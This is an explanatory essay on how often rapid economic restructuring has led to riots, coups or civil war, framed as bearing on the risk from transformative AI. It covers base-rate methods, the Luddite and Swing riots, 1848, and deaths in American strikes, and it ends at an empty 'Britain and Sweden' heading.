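# How often rapid economic change has led to violence, and what that implies for the AI transition

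## What is a base rate of violence, and how high is it in an ordinary year?

Economic restructuring is a change that, within years or a few decades, moves a large share of workers out of their jobs or industries, or into firms with a different form of ownership. Examples include the mechanization of English textile work and the sale of state-owned factories in Eastern Europe after 1989. Some restructurings came with riots, revolution or civil war, while others passed with strikes, emigration and lost elections. How often each happened in earlier changes of comparable size is almost the only evidence for judging the risk that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, could pose to social peace.

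A base rate is how often an event happens in a defined set of comparable cases, called the reference class. It gives a first estimate for a new case, before anyone considers the details. Suppose that 3 of 40 countries that privatized most of their industry within ten years had a civil war in those years. The base rate in that reference class is 7.5 percent. Whether that is high depends on how many countries have a civil war in any ten-year period, with or without privatization. The usual unit for this ordinary rate is the country-year, one country observed for one year. If 20 civil wars start in 50 countries over 20 years, the rate is 20 per 1,000 country-years, or 2 per 100. This rate counts only the start of each conflict, called its onset, and not the years in which it continues.

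### What counts as violence

Writers on this subject often use one word for very different kinds of events, although the rate of one kind is no guide to the rate of another. Unrest means collective protest, peaceful or not, including demonstrations, strikes and riots. Political violence means physical force used by citizens or the state against people or property for a political or collective end. Either can happen without the other, as when a march stays peaceful or a conspirator shoots a minister in a place with no unrest.

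Most protests are peaceful. Raleigh (2026), in her newsletter *Raleigh Report*, looked at over a million events from about six years of records kept by ACLED, the conflict-monitoring organization she heads. Of these, 88.7 percent were protests and 11.3 percent were riots, which she defines as violent demonstrations and mob violence. The violent share was higher, at 14.7 percent, for events over electricity, water, fuel and roads. She also writes that protests and riots don't generally come before larger conflicts, because the people who take part are unlikely recruits for a war. This is her expert judgment and she doesn't test it, but it is consistent with riots being far more common than wars.

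Some events fall between a riot and a war. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish university project whose counts many researchers use, has a separate category for violent political protest, in which informally organized civilians challenge a state over government or territory, with at least 25 casualties in a year. *Violent Political Protest* (Svensson, Schaftenaar and Allansson, 2022) introduced the data for 1989 to 2019. *Business Cycles with Revolutions* (Kent and Phan, 2014) instead uses mass campaigns, in which at least 1,000 people act together over time, under recognizable leaders, to change a government, its institutions or its policy. These include both violent and nonviolent campaigns.

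Homicide is counted separately from political violence because most killers have private motives. Murders can rise in a town after its mill shuts without anyone there making a political demand. Criminologists report homicides per 100,000 residents, a rate that can't be converted into a number of riots or wars. Assassination, the killing of a public figure for political reasons, needs only a few people and little public support. *Austerity and Anarchy*, by Ponticelli and Voth, nevertheless combines assassinations with demonstrations, riots, general strikes and attempted revolutions in one yearly count of incidents, so its total mixes peaceful and deadly events.

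A coup can also happen without a crowd. Powell and Thyne still update the list of coups they compiled in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). They define a coup as any open, illegal attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the person who governs, and they call it successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. According to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a manuscript on how rulers lose office, 245 coups on that list removed a government between 1950 and 2024.

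The best-known definition of civil war comes from Fearon and Laitin's *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003). It requires fighting between a state and an organized group that wants to take over the government, take power in a region or change policy by force. The conflict must kill at least 1,000 people in all and average at least 100 deaths a year, with at least 100 dead on each side. The last condition excludes massacres of people who could not fight back, and so excludes much of state repression, the force a government uses against its own population. There is no equally clean count of repression. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) records about 76,500 deaths from "one-sided violence" against civilians in 2025, but that year's total was high mainly because of the massacres at El Fasher in Sudan, where a paramilitary force, not the government, did the killing.

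### The ordinary rates

*Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War* (Ciccone, 2025) uses UCDP's threshold of 1,000 battle deaths in a single calendar year for a war, which is stricter than Fearon and Laitin's. Its countries are also poorer on average. The stricter threshold should lower the rate, while greater poverty should raise it, and the resulting rate is close to Fearon and Laitin's. The table compares these rates with those for campaigns, coups and unrest.

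| Event | Places and years | Threshold | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil war onset | 161 countries, 1945–99 | 1,000 deaths in all, 100 a year on average | 1.92 per 100 country-years | Fearon and Laitin |
| Civil war onset | 118 low- and middle-income countries, 1980–2007 | 1,000 battle deaths in a calendar year | 2.1 per 100 | Ciccone |
| Civil war onset | Sub-Saharan Africa, 1980–2007 | the same | 2.6 per 100 | Ciccone |
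| Start of a mass campaign | 157 countries, 1960–2006 | 1,000 participants | 84 campaigns, about 1.1 per 100 | Kent and Phan |
| Successful coup | World, 1950–2024 | power for seven days | 245 coups, about 3.3 a year worldwide | *Leadership Transitions and Survival* |
| Incident of unrest | 25 European countries, 1919–2008 | an event on record, mainly from *The New York Times* | 1.6 incidents per country-year | Ponticelli and Voth |

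Fearon and Laitin's rate comes from 127 civil war starts in 6,610 country-years, or about 1.9 per 100. Thirteen of the wars were anticolonial, such as the Algerian war against France, and Fearon and Laitin assign these to the empire concerned. Without them the rate falls to about 1.7. Revising the list of wars also changes the rate, even when the definition stays the same. The 2002 draft of the article had 122 wars and a rate of 1.85. Between draft and publication, the number of wars in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union went from nine to thirteen, and the rate for the late 1940s rose by about a quarter, from 3.7 to 4.6 per 100.

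The rate also varies widely by region. Asia had about three onsets per 100 country-years, and Africa, the Middle East and Latin America had about two. The group that Fearon and Laitin call "the West" had two wars in the whole period, excluding anticolonial wars. If that group had about 20 countries observed for 55 years, or 1,100 country-years, its rate was roughly 0.2 per 100, a tenth of the world rate. A forecaster should therefore start from a lower base rate for Canada than for Chad.

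Newspapers usually report the number of wars in progress rather than the rate at which wars start. In Fearon and Laitin's data, 2.31 civil wars started each year on average and only about 1.85 ended, so the number in progress grew. By 1999, 25 were under way and about one country in six had one, even though the yearly start rate was only 2 in 100 countries. The current UCDP figures, from Uppsala University, also count conflicts in progress. In 2025 there were 65 with a state on at least one side, the most since the series began in 1946. Thirteen of them reached 1,000 battle deaths in the year, the most since 1992. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, finds these 65 conflicts in 35 countries, a little under a fifth of the world's states. Rustad (2025) counted 61 conflicts in 36 countries the year before, so the record came from more conflicts per country. *Global trends in armed conflict*,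 from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, puts the number of states with armed conflict in 2025 at 49, also one fewer than in 2024.

Calculating an onset rate from the UCDP records requires further choices, which *UCDP Onset Dataset Codebook* (Öberg, Dale and Yilmaz, 2024) describes. The threshold is 25 battle deaths, much lower than for a war. Renewed fighting counts as a new onset after a period of quiet, for which the codebook offers six lengths, from one year to twenty. If a rebellion stops in 1992 and resumes in 1997, it is a new onset under the one-, two- and three-year rules and a continuation under the five-year rule. One version of the data leaves out countries already at war, on the grounds that they cannot start a civil conflict while they have one. Another includes them and can count several onsets for the same country. These choices produce different base rates from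 the same history, so a figure quoted without its rules is hard to compare with any other.

The base rate of coups can depend heavily on the period chosen. At 3.3 successful coups a year, and with very roughly 150 independent states in an average year since 1950, the long-run rate is about 2 per 100 country-years. In the decade before 2021, according to the news site Noon Post, which used Powell and Thyne's data, there was about one successful coup a year worldwide, or about 0.5 per 100 country-years. In 2021 there were four in Africa and one in Myanmar. The rate also depends on what counts as a coup. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026, of which 472 were successful coups, 408 were failed attempts and 281 were conspiracies.

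Unrest is far more common than any of these. The European average of 1.6 incidents a year breaks down into five or six riots per country in a decade, about as many demonstrations, and fewer than two each of assassinations and general strikes. This average is not the probability of unrest in a given year, since one year may have dozens of incidents and the next none. It was 1.8 between the world wars, 1.3 after 1945 and 0.68 from 1994 on, so 1.6 is more than double the recent rate. Incidents are more common when growth is slow, averaging a little over 2 in the third of country-years with the weakest growth and 1.3 to 1.5 in the rest. Ponticelli and Voth link unrest more firmly to budget cuts, the subject of their paper, than to growth. Their main source is an American newspaper, so their counts probably miss small events in countries it covered thinly.

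### From one year to ten

Restructuring takes years, so a yearly rate needs converting. If p is the chance of an onset in one year and the years are independent, the chance of no onset in n years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the chance of violence breaking out is 2 percent a year, an illustrative figure, the chance of at least one onset in ten years is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent. Adding the yearly chances would give 20 percent, which is too high because it counts a decade with two onsets twice. The invented figure of 7.5 percent for privatizing countries would be low compared with 18 percent.

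Real years are not independent, and Fearon and Laitin's totals show how far off the formula is. Their data cover the average country for 41 years. At 1.92 percent a year, about 55 percent of the 161 countries should have had at least one civil war, but only 73 did, about 45 percent. Using the average length of observation for every country accounts for a little of the gap. The wars were also concentrated in some countries. France with its empire, Indonesia, and the Soviet Union with Russia had six onsets each, while most countries had none.

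One reason is that some countries have a persistently higher risk than others. If half of all countries had no risk and the other half had a risk of 4 percent a year, the average would still be 2 percent. Over ten years, 17 percent of all countries would have at least one onset, close to the 18 percent the formula gives. The error grows with the horizon, and over fifty years the share would be 44 percent, compared with the formula's 64 percent.

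Episodes can also last for years, so the share of country-years with a campaign under way is higher than the yearly risk that one starts. Kent and Phan's 84 campaigns lasted almost six years on average, or about 490 country-years in total. That would be 6.7 percent of country-years if all 157 countries had existed throughout the 47 years. Using 6.7 percent as the yearly risk in the formula would predict a campaign in half of all countries each decade. The start rate of 1.1 percent predicts one in 11 percent of countries.

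Some periods are bad for the whole world, like the late 1940s, which had 4.6 civil wars per 100 country-years. The formula also assumes that the yearly risk, p, stays constant, which may not hold during a restructuring. If an economic shock doubled the yearly risk from 2 to 4 percent and kept it there for ten years, the chance over the decade would rise from 18 to 34 percent.

### Three explanations

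Researchers disagree about why an economic change should raise p at all. One explanation is opportunity cost, which is what a person gives up by turning to crime or rebellion, chiefly legal earnings. A miner whose mine has closed, or a coffee grower whose crop has lost half its price, gives up less by joining a gang or militia, so armed groups can recruit more cheaply. The theory predicts more violence where earnings fall, whether or not people are angry. The evidence on farm prices mostly agrees. In a review of 46 natural experiments, *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2021) concludes that higher agricultural prices reduce conflict in the regions that grow the crops. But Bazzi and Blattman (2011), in *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, found little sign that price shocks lead to conflict or coups, and they suspect that errors and publication bias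 have distorted the literature. Higher prices could also increase conflict by filling the treasury and making the state a richer prize, though Bazzi and Blattman's evidence contradicts this idea most strongly.

Grievance explanations hold that people rebel out of anger, which opportunity-cost explanations leave out. People may be angry because a change has treated them unjustly, raised their hopes and then disappointed them, or broken up a village order that gave them a place. Scholars in the Cold War decades traced rebellion to inequality, rapid growth and the frustrations of modernization. If broad grievances caused civil wars, democracies and states that respect civil liberties should have fewer civil wars than dictatorships with the same income per head, but Fearon and Laitin found that they do not. They accept that rebels have grievances, but argue that grievances are too common to distinguish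 the countries where war breaks out, and that a few hundred determined fighters can sustain an insurgency without wide support. Their argument is strong for guerrilla war but much weaker for general strikes and riots, which need crowds.

Fearon and Laitin think weak states best explain civil war. Where the government has little money, poor local policing and a corrupt army, a small armed band can survive in the countryside. Such an army often answers attacks with indiscriminate reprisals, which drive neutral villagers to the rebels. Mountains, a large population and bases across the border also help the rebels, and political instability at the center or the sudden loss of a foreign patron can weaken a government that had been coping. On this account, an economic shock leads to war mainly where it damages the state, and a rich state can withstand a great deal of public anger. The strongest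 evidence is the link between low income and civil war, but that link could arise because poor people have less to lose or because poor states have worse police. Comparing rich countries with poor ones cannot separate the two explanations.

### How researchers isolate an economic shock

Such a comparison also can't show which way the cause runs, because war makes countries poor. Researchers mostly use two designs to get around this. One uses an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through that cause. In countries that depend on rain-fed farming, researchers can use rainfall, because it changes incomes and conflict doesn't affect it. They first estimate how much of each year's income growth rainfall predicts, then test whether that predicted part is related to conflict. This method assumes that rainfall affects conflict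 only through income. If heavy rain also washes out roads and keeps soldiers in their barracks, the estimate mixes those effects with the effect of income.

The other design uses regional exposure, an estimate of how hard an economic shock hits a place based on the industries it had beforehand. Suppose 40 percent of workers in one town are weavers, compared with 5 percent in another. If new looms remove 30 percent of weaving jobs across the country, the predicted loss is 12 percent of all jobs in the first town and 1.5 percent in the second. The researcher then checks whether riots rose more in the first town. Nobody in either town chose the looms' arrival, and each town's mix of industries dates from before it.

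Ciccone applies the same logic to whole countries. For each country he takes the world prices of its exports and weights them by their share in its trade:

log P = e₁ log p₁ + e₂ log p₂ + …

where each e is an export share and each p a world price. He holds the shares fixed. A country that is sliding toward war may lose its harvests and its export trade before the first battle, and shares that vary with time would carry that decline into the supposed cause. The choice decides the result. With fixed shares, a rise of one standard deviation in the three-year agricultural price shock lowered the yearly risk of civil war by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points between 1957 and 2007. With shares that change over time Ciccone found no significant effect. The size of the effect shows what a base rate is for: a reduction of about 30 percent sounds dramatic, and it takes a risk of roughly 1.8 percent a year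 down to about 1.3.

Both designs compare places, so neither produces a national total. Suppose that after the looms arrive, the weaving towns have 5 riots a year each and the other towns have 2, a gap of 3. If every town would have had 2 riots anyway, the looms caused 3 in each weaving town and none elsewhere. But the looms may also have caused riots in the other towns, through migrants in search of work, higher taxes for poor relief or a national political movement. If no town would otherwise have had a riot, the looms caused 5 in each weaving town and 2 in each of the others, and the gap is still 3. The comparison cannot distinguish these two cases, and it detects less of an effect the more evenly the effect spreads. Ciccone's estimates have the same limit because his equations include year effects, terms that absorb whatever changes for all countries at once. American inflation therefore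 drops out of his estimates, as would a worldwide rise in violence.

### Famous cases

Selective memory distorts base rates more than any of this, because people tend to remember the restructurings that turned violent. Suppose 10 out of 100 restructurings turned violent, and historians wrote about all 10 of those but only about 10 of the 90 peaceful ones. A reader would find about 20 cases, half of them violent, and would estimate the rate of violence at 50 percent when it was 10 percent.

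The years people remember for unrest are extreme cases in the European data. Italy in 1947 had 38 incidents, including 19 riots and 7 general strikes, which is about 24 times the average for a country-year. Germany in 1923 had five attempted revolutions, the most in the data, with communist risings in Saxony and Thuringia, Hitler's putsch in Munich and a separatist movement in the Rhineland. Accounts of economic distress and political violence usually include both years but leave out the hundreds of country-years in which prices rose or factories shut and little happened. Calculating a base rate requires counting those years too. Researchers can do this by choosing cases by the size of the economic change before looking at what followed, for instance by including every country where a given share of workers left farming within thirty years.

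Selection can also bias the rate downward. Fearon and Laitin point out that the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler started with 79 civil wars but dropped about 34 because the economic statistics they needed did not exist. Poor countries at war tend not to keep such statistics, so a rate based only on countries with good statistics will probably be too low.

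## Why did English workers break machines, and why only in some places?

English machine-breaking is one of the best-remembered cases, so by itself it can't show how often new technology leads to violence. But the records of its second great wave, the Swing riots of 1830 to 1832, cover the thousands of parishes that stayed quiet as well as those that rioted, and economists have used them to find out how the two groups differed. The first wave, the Luddite attacks of 1811 to 1816, is better known but harder to measure.

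### The Luddites

The Luddites were textile workers who signed threatening letters in the name of Ned Ludd, an apprentice who, according to legend, had flattened his knitting machine with a hammer. They came from several trades with different complaints, as Randall describes in *Engines of Mischief* (2006). The knitters around Nottingham worked on stocking frames, which most of them rented. They objected to falling piece rates and to "wide frames", on which women and apprentices with little training could make cloth for cheap stockings, but not to the stocking frame itself. Breaking frames put pressure on the merchants who employed them. On 11 March 1811 a crowd broke fifty frames in the village of Arnold, and two weeks later the merchants recommended a return to the old prices. The truce seems to have held over the summer but broke down as winter approached. In Yorkshire, by contrast, the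 attackers were croppers, who trimmed the surface of woolen cloth by hand and whose work the new shearing frames replaced. In Lancashire and Cheshire the targets included steam looms.

The historian Carl Griffin argues that much machine-breaking was a way of bargaining with employers, and that workers often attacked a machine because it was the employer's property. In his *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, the main outbreaks all came in years of crisis or depression (1811, 1816, 1826 and 1830). By 1811 the textile trades had lost their American market because of the economic war with Napoleon, and two poor harvests had made food expensive. Both the slump and the machines contributed to the Luddite attacks, but it is hard to say how much each mattered.

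Most of the violence was against property, and Wakefield Historical Society's *The Luddite Risings of 1812* describes attacks on people as isolated exceptions. A reward poster reproduced in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* describes masked men with pistols who beat a knitter near Nottingham before breaking his five frames. In April 1812 the defenders of Rawfolds mill in Yorkshire shot two attackers dead, according to HiSCoD, a database of historical social conflicts. The same month Luddites clashed with soldiers at a mill in Middleton, near Manchester. Luddites ambushed and murdered one mill owner, William Horsfall.

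The government deployed about 12,000 troops, and Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged three men for Horsfall's murder and then fourteen more on a single day, most of them for the attack on Rawfolds, according to Executed Today's *1813*. Between the two waves, in 1826, soldiers at Chatterton in Lancashire fired 600 bullets at a crowd of 3,000 and killed four people, according to The Open University's *Chatterton, April 1826*.

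### What the threshing machine took away

The Swing rioters were mostly farm laborers, named after "Captain Swing", the invented leader whose name they signed on threatening letters. Many of them depended on threshing, or beating harvested grain loose from its husks. Men did this by hand with a flail, a stick swung overhead, in winter, when farms had little other work. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, cite an estimate that threshing brought in up to half of a rural laborer's winter income. A landowner near Canterbury reported that his parish had no machines and 23 barns, where at least fifteen men could find threshing work until May.

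Andrew Meikle invented a working threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and unreliable, but after 1810 the machines became cheaper and spread faster. A horse-driven machine raised output per worker about fivefold and a water-driven one about tenfold. Work that had kept laborers busy for months now took weeks, according to two economists quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019). The machine created little new work for the men it replaced, since farmers ran it with horses, women and boys. Threshing had occupied up to a quarter of farm workers, who made up 39 percent of all workers in the average parish, so the machine threatened the winter work of at most about a tenth of that parish's workforce.

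Caprettini and Voth's study, based on an official inquiry of 1834, suggests that winter unemployment among laborers was about two percentage points higher where machines had spread, while summer unemployment was no different. They report winter rates of 7.6 percent in places with machines and 5.5 percent elsewhere, but these figures are probably the gap between winter and summer unemployment, because their own table gives an average winter rate of 12.8 percent and an average gap of 5.5 points. *Rage against the machines*, a longer version of the study, also describes the effect of a machine as about two points on top of that gap. Two points seems little for the loss of work worth half a winter's income. Many laborers probably kept some work on fewer days or lower pay, which a count of the unemployed would miss.

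### Counting machines and riots

Caprettini and Voth used newspaper advertisements to locate threshing machines, because no register of the machines exists. Notices of farms for sale or lease often listed a threshing machine among the assets. They searched almost 119,000 issues of 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 and found 549 advertisements naming machines in 466 parishes. They added machines described in county surveys of agriculture. For the riots, they used a list of more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, which local historians had compiled from court records and newspapers. The incidents include arson, machine-breaking, robbery, attacks on officials and threatening letters. Their sample has 9,674 parishes in England and Wales, and 86 percent had no incidents.

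The probability of at least one riot was 13.6 percent in parishes with no machine on record and 26.1 percent in parishes that had one. Most of this difference remains after allowing for population density, the share of farm workers and the distance from the first riots in Kent, with each machine adding 9 to 11 percentage points. About three-quarters of the additional riots in machine parishes were of kinds other than machine-breaking, such as fires and threats, so the difference is not simply due to the other parishes having no machines to break.

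Threshing machines alone did not set off riots. Griffin notes that in many places they had run for decades without collective opposition. Caprettini and Voth see the same pattern in older newspaper reports of arson and machine-breaking. Before 1820, parishes with machines had no more of these attacks than parishes without them. In the 1820s they had more, and in 1830–32 the difference was larger still.

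### How many riots did a machine cause?

The doubled probability may not accurately measure the machines' effect. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where laborers were already angry, or the parishes that bought them may have differed in some unrecorded way. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrumental variable, as other researchers use rainfall. Early machines could thresh only wheat profitably. Much British clay is heavy and holds water, which makes wheat harder to grow, so farmers there had less use for a machine. Farmers did not choose their soil type, and parishes with heavy soil were much like the rest in population density, farm employment, spending on poor relief and earlier unrest.

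The calculation has two steps. A parish entirely on heavy soil had on average 0.034 fewer recorded machines than one with none, and 0.218 fewer riots. If soil affected riots only through machines, then one machine caused

0.218 / 0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots.

Comparing riots directly with recorded machines gives only 0.39 riots per machine, about a sixteenth as many. Caprettini and Voth think this figure is too low because cautious farmers avoided machines in restless districts and because the records miss most machines. Newspapers had advertised a machine in only 36 (11 percent) of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines.

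The larger figure cannot be right as it stands. At 6.4 riots each, the roughly 600 machines recorded in the sample would account for some 3,800 riots, but only about 3,000 took place. The missing machines probably distort both estimates. If the records included only one machine in nine everywhere, clay soil would have kept away nine times as many machines as the figures show, and the larger estimate would fall to about 0.7 riots per machine. The simple estimate would rise to about 0.7 too, because nearly half of the parishes with no recorded machine would in fact have had one.

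This calculation is rough, and it leaves the implied total of 3,800 riots unchanged. Soil may have affected riots in some other way, or the estimate may be high by chance. When Caprettini and Voth allow for similarities between nearby parishes, the margin of error around 6.4 runs from roughly 0.4 to 12. When they compare parishes only within the same county, the estimate falls to 4.4. They calculate that a direct effect of soil would have to explain about three-quarters of the link between soil and riots before the effect of machines lost statistical significance. There is therefore good evidence that machines caused riots, but poor evidence of how many. The rise from 13.6 to 26.1 percent is a safer guide to the size of the effect than either estimate of riots per machine.

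### The option of leaving

A laborer who lost his winter work could protest or go elsewhere, choices the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice" and "exit". Caprettini and Voth expected fewer riots where leaving was easier. They divided the parishes by distance to the nearest of 15 manufacturing centers, including Manchester, Leeds and Birmingham. Each recorded machine was associated with 0.54 more riots in the more distant half and 0.17 more in the nearer half. This fits the opportunity-cost explanation of violence, because a man who could find factory work had more to lose from arrest.

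The evidence for the exit option is weaker than the main result. Caprettini and Voth call it suggestive because the soil instrument is too weak to use on half the sample, so they fell back on simple comparisons. They also write that parishes near manufacturing centers saw fewer protests, but their table gives the same average for both halves of the sample, 0.31 riots per parish. Nearby factories seem to have weakened the link between machines and riots without reducing the total number of riots.

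Leaving was also costly, even for those within reach of a town. Each parish supported its own poor, and about a fifth of a farm laborer's income came from this relief on average. He lost the right to it if he moved to another parish, as Aidt and Leon (2018) explain in *Structural factors or contagion?*

The second condition that changed the effect of machines was enclosure, the conversion of common land into private farms. A family that kept a cow on the common had something to fall back on in winter, and enclosure took it away. Caprettini and Voth found that a machine was associated with 0.62 more riots in districts with more enclosure than the median, compared with 0.22 in the rest. Aidt and Leon, however, found that parishes enclosed before 1830 had no more riots than others in the same county. The two results are compatible if enclosure mattered mainly where a machine had also taken the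 winter work. But Caprettini and Voth had enclosure figures only for whole districts, and only for about two-thirds of their parishes, so their result is less precise than it looks.

### Harvests, soldiers and neighbors

Machines were one cause among several. The harvest of 1829 had failed, the spring and summer of 1830 were unusually wet, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium arrived the same year. These events help explain why the riots came in 1830, after the machines had been spreading for two decades. They do less to explain why one parish rioted and the next did not. Caprettini and Voth's estimate of the effect of machines barely changes when they account for local weather and enclosure. Discontent with poor relief is another possible cause, but Aidt and Leon found that property values, which determined how much a parish could raise for relief, had no effect on rioting.

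Some historians blame the riots on soldiers who came home from the Napoleonic Wars. Caprettini and Voth found fewer riots in parishes that had more men relative to women in 1801, and they reason that these parishes had sent fewer men to fight. This evidence is weak because the census was taken almost thirty years before the riots and a shortage of men can have other causes.

Riots needed organizers as well as angry laborers. In Aidt and Leon's comparison of 10,335 English parishes, riots were more common in the low-wage, grain-growing south and east. Within counties, they were more common where more craftsmen, traders and professionals lived, and in parishes that had sent more petitions to Parliament. Shoemakers and other craftsmen could often read, and some held radical opinions. About 16 percent of the arrested rioters whose occupation is known were craftsmen or traders. The parish characteristics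 in the comparison, which do not include threshing machines, together explain only 17 percent of the differences in riots.

Contagion may explain much of the rest. Aidt and Leon estimate that one unexpected riot led to 2.65 more in other parishes. But they compare total riots in neighboring parishes over the whole period, and neighbors resemble each other. If two adjoining parishes both had threshing machines, which the comparison leaves out, their riots would look like contagion even if neither had set off the other.

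Aidt, Leon and Satchell (2021), in *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, avoid this problem by following each parish from week to week, which removes the effect of its lasting characteristics. An additional riot within ten kilometers raised the expected number of riots in a parish the next week by 0.0029, more than half the weekly average of 0.0054. The average parish had 34 neighbors within that distance, so each riot led to about 0.1 more in the following week, and about 0.13 in the long run. That is a twentieth of the earlier estimate. In the middle weeks of the rising, however, one riot led to about 1.7 others in the next week, a rate at which riots keep multiplying until something stops them.

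News of the riots spread through personal contacts and local fairs. Aidt and colleagues found no sign that it spread along coach routes or through newspapers. Arrests reduced later riots in the same parish but had no effect in neighboring parishes. Fires and anonymous letters spread more easily than machine-breaking, which needed a crowd and a machine.

### Who killed whom

The Swing rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. They also burned barns and stacks of grain, robbed people, and assaulted poor-law officials. Yet the only recorded death during the riots was of a rioter killed by a soldier or farmer. The courts sentenced 252 people to death, but the government hanged only 19 of them. Judges sent another 481 to penal colonies in Australia and 644 to prison.

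The local authorities had been slow to respond, and many of the volunteers they relied on sympathized with the laborers. A new government took office in November 1830 and cracked down harder, arresting about 2,000 people by the end of the year. Aidt and colleagues also attribute the end of the riots in early 1831 to the small number of targets in each parish and the return of farm work as spring approached.

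| Episode | Workers affected | Years | Violence | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites | Knitters, croppers and cotton workers in three regions; national share uncertain | 1811–16, mainly 1811–12 | Machine-breaking, arson, one assassination | At least 2 attackers shot, 1 mill owner murdered, at least 17 men hanged |
| Swing riots | Up to a quarter of farm workers, for part of the year | 1830–32, mainly August 1830 to early 1831 | Arson, machine-breaking, robbery, threats | 1 rioter killed, 19 hanged |

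How violent these episodes look depends on the measure. A count of incidents would make 1830 one of the worst years in English history, while a list of conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths would leave it out. Although few people died, the riots frightened the governing class and helped to bring about the Reform Act of 1832, which widened the vote. They may also have slowed the spread of machines. In an earlier draft of their study, Caprettini and Voth (2017) report that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted.

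## Why was industrialization bloodier in some countries, and when did mechanization pass quietly?

The Swing rioters wrecked hundreds of machines but killed nobody. Industrial conflict over the next hundred years was often deadlier, especially in the United States. Most of it was about wages, food or the right to form a union, and most of the dead were protesters shot by soldiers, police or company guards.

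### Silesia and 1848

In June 1844 about 3,000 weavers revolted in Peterswaldau and Langenbielau, two villages in Silesia, then a Prussian province. They worked at home on handlooms for merchants who paid them by the piece. The merchants had cut the piece rates as machine-made cloth, much of it British, took over their markets. The weavers could not reach the British machines, so they attacked the merchants, wrecking the house and stores of a firm they considered the worst payer. Soldiers fired into the crowd and killed eleven people.

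Four years later revolutions broke out across much of Europe. Potato blight and poor grain harvests had driven up food prices from 1845 to 1847, and an industrial slump followed. Helge Berger and Mark Spoerer compared 27 countries in *Economic Crises and the European Revolutions of 1848* (2001) and concluded that immediate hardship, and the fear of it, set off the revolutions. Hunger alone doesn't explain the timing well, because food prices had fallen well before the first revolts of 1848, though the slump had not ended. Ireland is even harder to explain, because about a million people died in its famine, yet the Irish rising of July 1848 ended at a farmhouse with two deaths. Starving people may be too weak to rebel, and many of the Irish emigrated.

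Machines played a small part in the violence of 1848. Carters and boatmen on the Rhine tore up railway track, and cutlery workers in Solingen destroyed iron foundries that had undercut them. The worst urban fighting had other causes. About 300 people died in Berlin in March after fighting broke out at a political demonstration. Several thousand died in Paris in June after the government moved to close the workshops that gave relief work to more than 100,000 unemployed people.

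### Deaths in American strikes

At least 1,129 people died in American strikes between 1877 and 1947, or about 16 a year. This count draws on six earlier compilations, dozens of case histories and searches of five newspapers, and it uses the lowest credible figure where accounts conflict. Philip Taft and Philip Ross, whose 1969 survey was long the standard one, documented more than 700 deaths and said their figures "grossly understate" the total. Even the larger count excludes killings in labor conflicts that were not strikes, such as those near Elaine, Arkansas, in 1919, when white mobs killed perhaps 200 Black farm laborers who were trying to organize. A separate list for 1916 to 1941 has another 240 deaths outside strikes, mostly of people who were Black or belonged to the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union.

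Strikes in which someone died rarely made up more than 1 percent of a year's strikes. Deaths were concentrated in a few industries and years. Coal mining accounted for about a third of them and the railroads for 18 percent, while shops and other services had seven deaths in seventy years. The worst year was 1877, when about 100 people died in a railroad strike that began over wage cuts during a depression.

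The victim's role is known for 602 of the deaths and the killer's for 636. Of the victims, 64 percent were strikers, organizers or sympathizers, 12 percent were strikebreakers or other workers who had stayed on the job, and 10 percent were bystanders. Company guards and law officers made up 6 percent each. Only 12 of the 602 were company executives or government officials. Among the known killers, 18 percent were on the labor side and 82 percent on the opposing side, mostly police, militia and soldiers. These shares could be somewhat off, since nearly half of the deaths lack such detail and the best-documented strikes may not be typical.

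Employers often hired armed men, whose presence could turn a picket into a battle. At the Homestead steel mill in Pennsylvania in 1892, strikers fought guards from the Pinkerton detective agency who arrived by barge, and eleven people died. At Ludlow, Colorado, in April 1914, militia fired on a tent colony of evicted miners. They shot five men and a boy, and two women and eleven children died when the tents burned. The strikers could be as ruthless. At Herrin, Illinois, in 1922, company guards killed three miners, and the next day miners killed nineteen strikebreakers, guards and company men.

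Taft's earlier article, *Violence in American Labor Disputes*, describes most American strikes as peaceful. Violence was uncommon where the employer already recognized the union and more common where the strikers were unorganized or fighting for recognition. Taft also names strike guards and private detectives as a frequent cause of clashes. But employers who expected trouble were the most likely to hire guards, so the guards' presence at violent strikes doesn't prove they caused all of the violence.

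Economic hardship had a mixed effect. Between 1901 and 1947, more people died in years with high unemployment and high immigration, which both increased competition for jobs. More also died in years when employers used more Black strikebreakers, though the data for that comparison end in 1930. But fewer died in years when real wages fell, contrary to what a theory of deprivation predicts. Deaths also rose when union membership changed quickly in either direction. After adjusting for the conditions recorded throughout the period, the deadliest years were 1919 to 1931, when employers campaigned against unions with government support, and the least deadly were 1932 to 1947, when federal law came to protect organizing. These are yearly national totals for less than half a century, so they can suggest causes but can't separate them cleanly.

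A low death toll could also result from fear. Deaths fell for up to three years after a massacre, and the accumulated killings seem to have reduced later strikes and slowed the growth of unions. After 1947, strikes became more frequent and much safer. They averaged 2,147 a year from 1914 to 1930 and 4,249 a year from 1950 to 1970, but there were only 31 known deaths between 1947 and 1970. About 12 percent of the later strikes were over union recognition, compared with 23 percent before 1930.

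### Britain and Sweden

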